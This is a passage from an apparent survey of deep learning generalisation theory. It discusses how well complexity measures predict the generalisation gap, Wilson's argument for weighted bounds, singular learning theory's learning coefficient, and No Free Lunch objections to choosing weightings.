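Even a loose bound would be informative if it rose and fell with the true gap. Researchers have tested whether complexity measures do this. These are numbers computed from the trained model and its training data, and they should be higher when the gap is larger. Many come from the main term of a bound.

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. They trained every network to the same training loss, so that differences in fit would not affect the results. They ranked the networks by each measure and by the generalisation gap, and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient.

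A measure can score well on this test just by tracking one setting that affects the gap. For example, a measure that perfectly reflected a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 overall. Jiang and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time and averaged the coefficients over the seven settings. The depth measure then scores only 0.11.

Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some were higher for networks with smaller gaps. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in several well-known bounds, had a strong negative correlation with the gap. This agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that such bounds can grow while test error falls.

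The best results came from measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the parameters move slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds with Gaussian noise contain such measures, because a network in a flat region can tolerate more noise and so has a smaller KL(Q‖P). Measures of the training process, such as its speed and the amount of noise in the gradients, could also predict the gap. This is some evidence that the path of training matters, though the caveat about learning rate and batch size that applied to fractal dimension applies here too.

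*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects that averages hide failures. If a theory is correct, its measure should work in every setting, not just most. The paper tested 24 such measures with 1.6 million comparisons of rankings. Each measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always got the direction of the change in generalisation wrong. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on SVHN, but none was reliable on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

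As with fractal dimension, these results are consistent with the bounds but make it harder to claim that flatness, norm or any other single measure explains why networks generalise.

### Wilson's case against a special role for the optimiser

Wilson argues that weighted bounds already explain most of what people find mysterious about deep learning. One example of a soft preference for simplicity is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise, just as a neural network can generalise well from structured data but also memorise random labels.

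On this view, the preference doesn't have to come from SGD. Wilson notes that anyone can compute a weighted bound without knowing which optimiser found the model. Full-batch gradient descent generalises nearly as well as SGD on large residual networks, and Chiang and colleagues got competitive results with Guess and Check. Wilson explains these results by the volume hypothesis, under which an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to find a bad solution. Wilson accepts that the biases of stochastic optimisers can improve generalisation, but argues that a model can generalise respectably without them.

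This evidence is weaker than it looks. The success of full-batch gradient descent shows that the noise from small batches is unnecessary, but the method still follows gradients from a particular starting point. SGD also clearly outperformed Guess and Check once Peleg and Hein gave SGD standard initial weights. The guessed networks may still perform respectably, but a theory of the typical solution doesn't explain why SGD does better. It has the same problem with the wide matrix factorisations of Alexander and colleagues.

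Wilson also says that recent bounds can become tighter as models grow. The 2023 bounds improved slightly with size, but those for pretrained GPT-2 and LLaMA2 got worse. Wilson adds that neural networks can have surprisingly tight bounds, and gives the example of an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That bound uses a prior chosen with part of the training data. With a prior fixed in advance, the corresponding bound is 58.2%.

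A more basic reply is that a bound may certify a model without explaining why training found it. Suppose two methods fit the same data, but one finds a network with a short description and the other finds one with a long description. The theorem gives the first network a good guarantee and the second a vacuous one, but we can't tell from it which network gradient descent will find. Similarly, Dziugaite and Roy showed that SGD's solutions lie near large regions of low training error, but left open whether SGD necessarily finds such regions.

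Wilson agrees with those who favour restriction that researchers should study the solutions networks actually reach, and says that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale affects a network's implicit preferences. The two sides disagree mainly about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. Wilson attributes most of it to the architecture and its size, while those who favour restriction attribute more of it to training.

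### Volume around a trained solution

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives a precise way to measure the volume around a solution. It considers the nearby parameter settings whose population loss is at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks, their volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss near the solution is x² + y², making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the area becomes only 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. With d parameters, λ is d/2 if the loss curves upwards in every direction, but it can be much lower in a neural network, where many changes to the parameters leave the function the same. The theory assumes Bayesian learning, which draws parameters with probability proportional to their prior weight times exp(−n × training loss), where n is the number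 of examples. The probability of ending in a region then depends mainly on n times its loss plus λ ln n, and the region with the lowest total is the most likely. A region with a smaller λ can therefore be more likely than another even if its loss is slightly higher.

SGD doesn't draw parameters this way. Commenters on the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagree about how much this matters. One expects the Bayesian probabilities of different regions to determine much of what SGD does. Another doubts that λ ln n is the most important term when a network has far more parameters than examples. A third notes that the theory shows that neural networks strongly favour some solutions, but doesn't explain why those solutions are good.

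### Why the data cannot supply the weights

Ebtekar and colleagues apply a similar objection to every weighting. They consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Of the 19^16 functions that agree with these observations, 19^15 give each possible answer for the input 0. If we weight all functions equally, we learn nothing from the observations about any other input. This is a simple case of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learner can beat chance on every possible problem.

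Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so it maps 0 to 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19, also fits the data, and it maps 0 to 9. Class size gives no reason to prefer the simpler function, because each function belongs to a class with only 361 members. The first belongs to the straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the second to the cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Uniform convergence limits overfitting equally for both classes, but a class can fit the data only if it contains a good approximation to the true function.

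A soft preference removes the need to choose a small class, since a flexible model can always fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this approach can no longer guarantee a small gap between training and test error unless the preference happens to suit the problem. If the true function has a low weight, any model that fits will probably have a low weight too, and the bound on its gap will be large.

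Learning the functions' weights from past experience doesn't solve the problem either, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. This limit also holds for evolution. If a population starts with every possible function in equal proportion, natural selection on the first three inputs leaves the survivors no better than chance on the fourth.

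The theorem behind a weighted bound still holds for any weights fixed in advance, and as Wilson points out, badly chosen weights only make the bound loose. When a trained model has a short description, the guarantee applies without any further assumption about the world. But the theorem can't explain why a model with a short description so often fits real data.

File length depends on the programming language, so it is not a neutral choice. Wilson answers that a compiler to translate between languages would usually take kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This is a good answer for language models. With 1.2 trillion training tokens, a 10-kilobyte compiler would contribute only about 0.00015 to the bound, before multiplying by the range of the loss. The answer is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the same compiler would add 80,000 bits, enough on their own to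 make the bound 0.74.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose weighting programs by how accessible they are to us. A program gets a high weight if it is short when written for a computer that already has access to all the information we possess. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data to be predicted. The method is impossible to compute, but they cite preliminary evidence that the most capable AI systems roughly approximate it. The theorem is about an ideal predictor and does not show that gradient descent leads to one.
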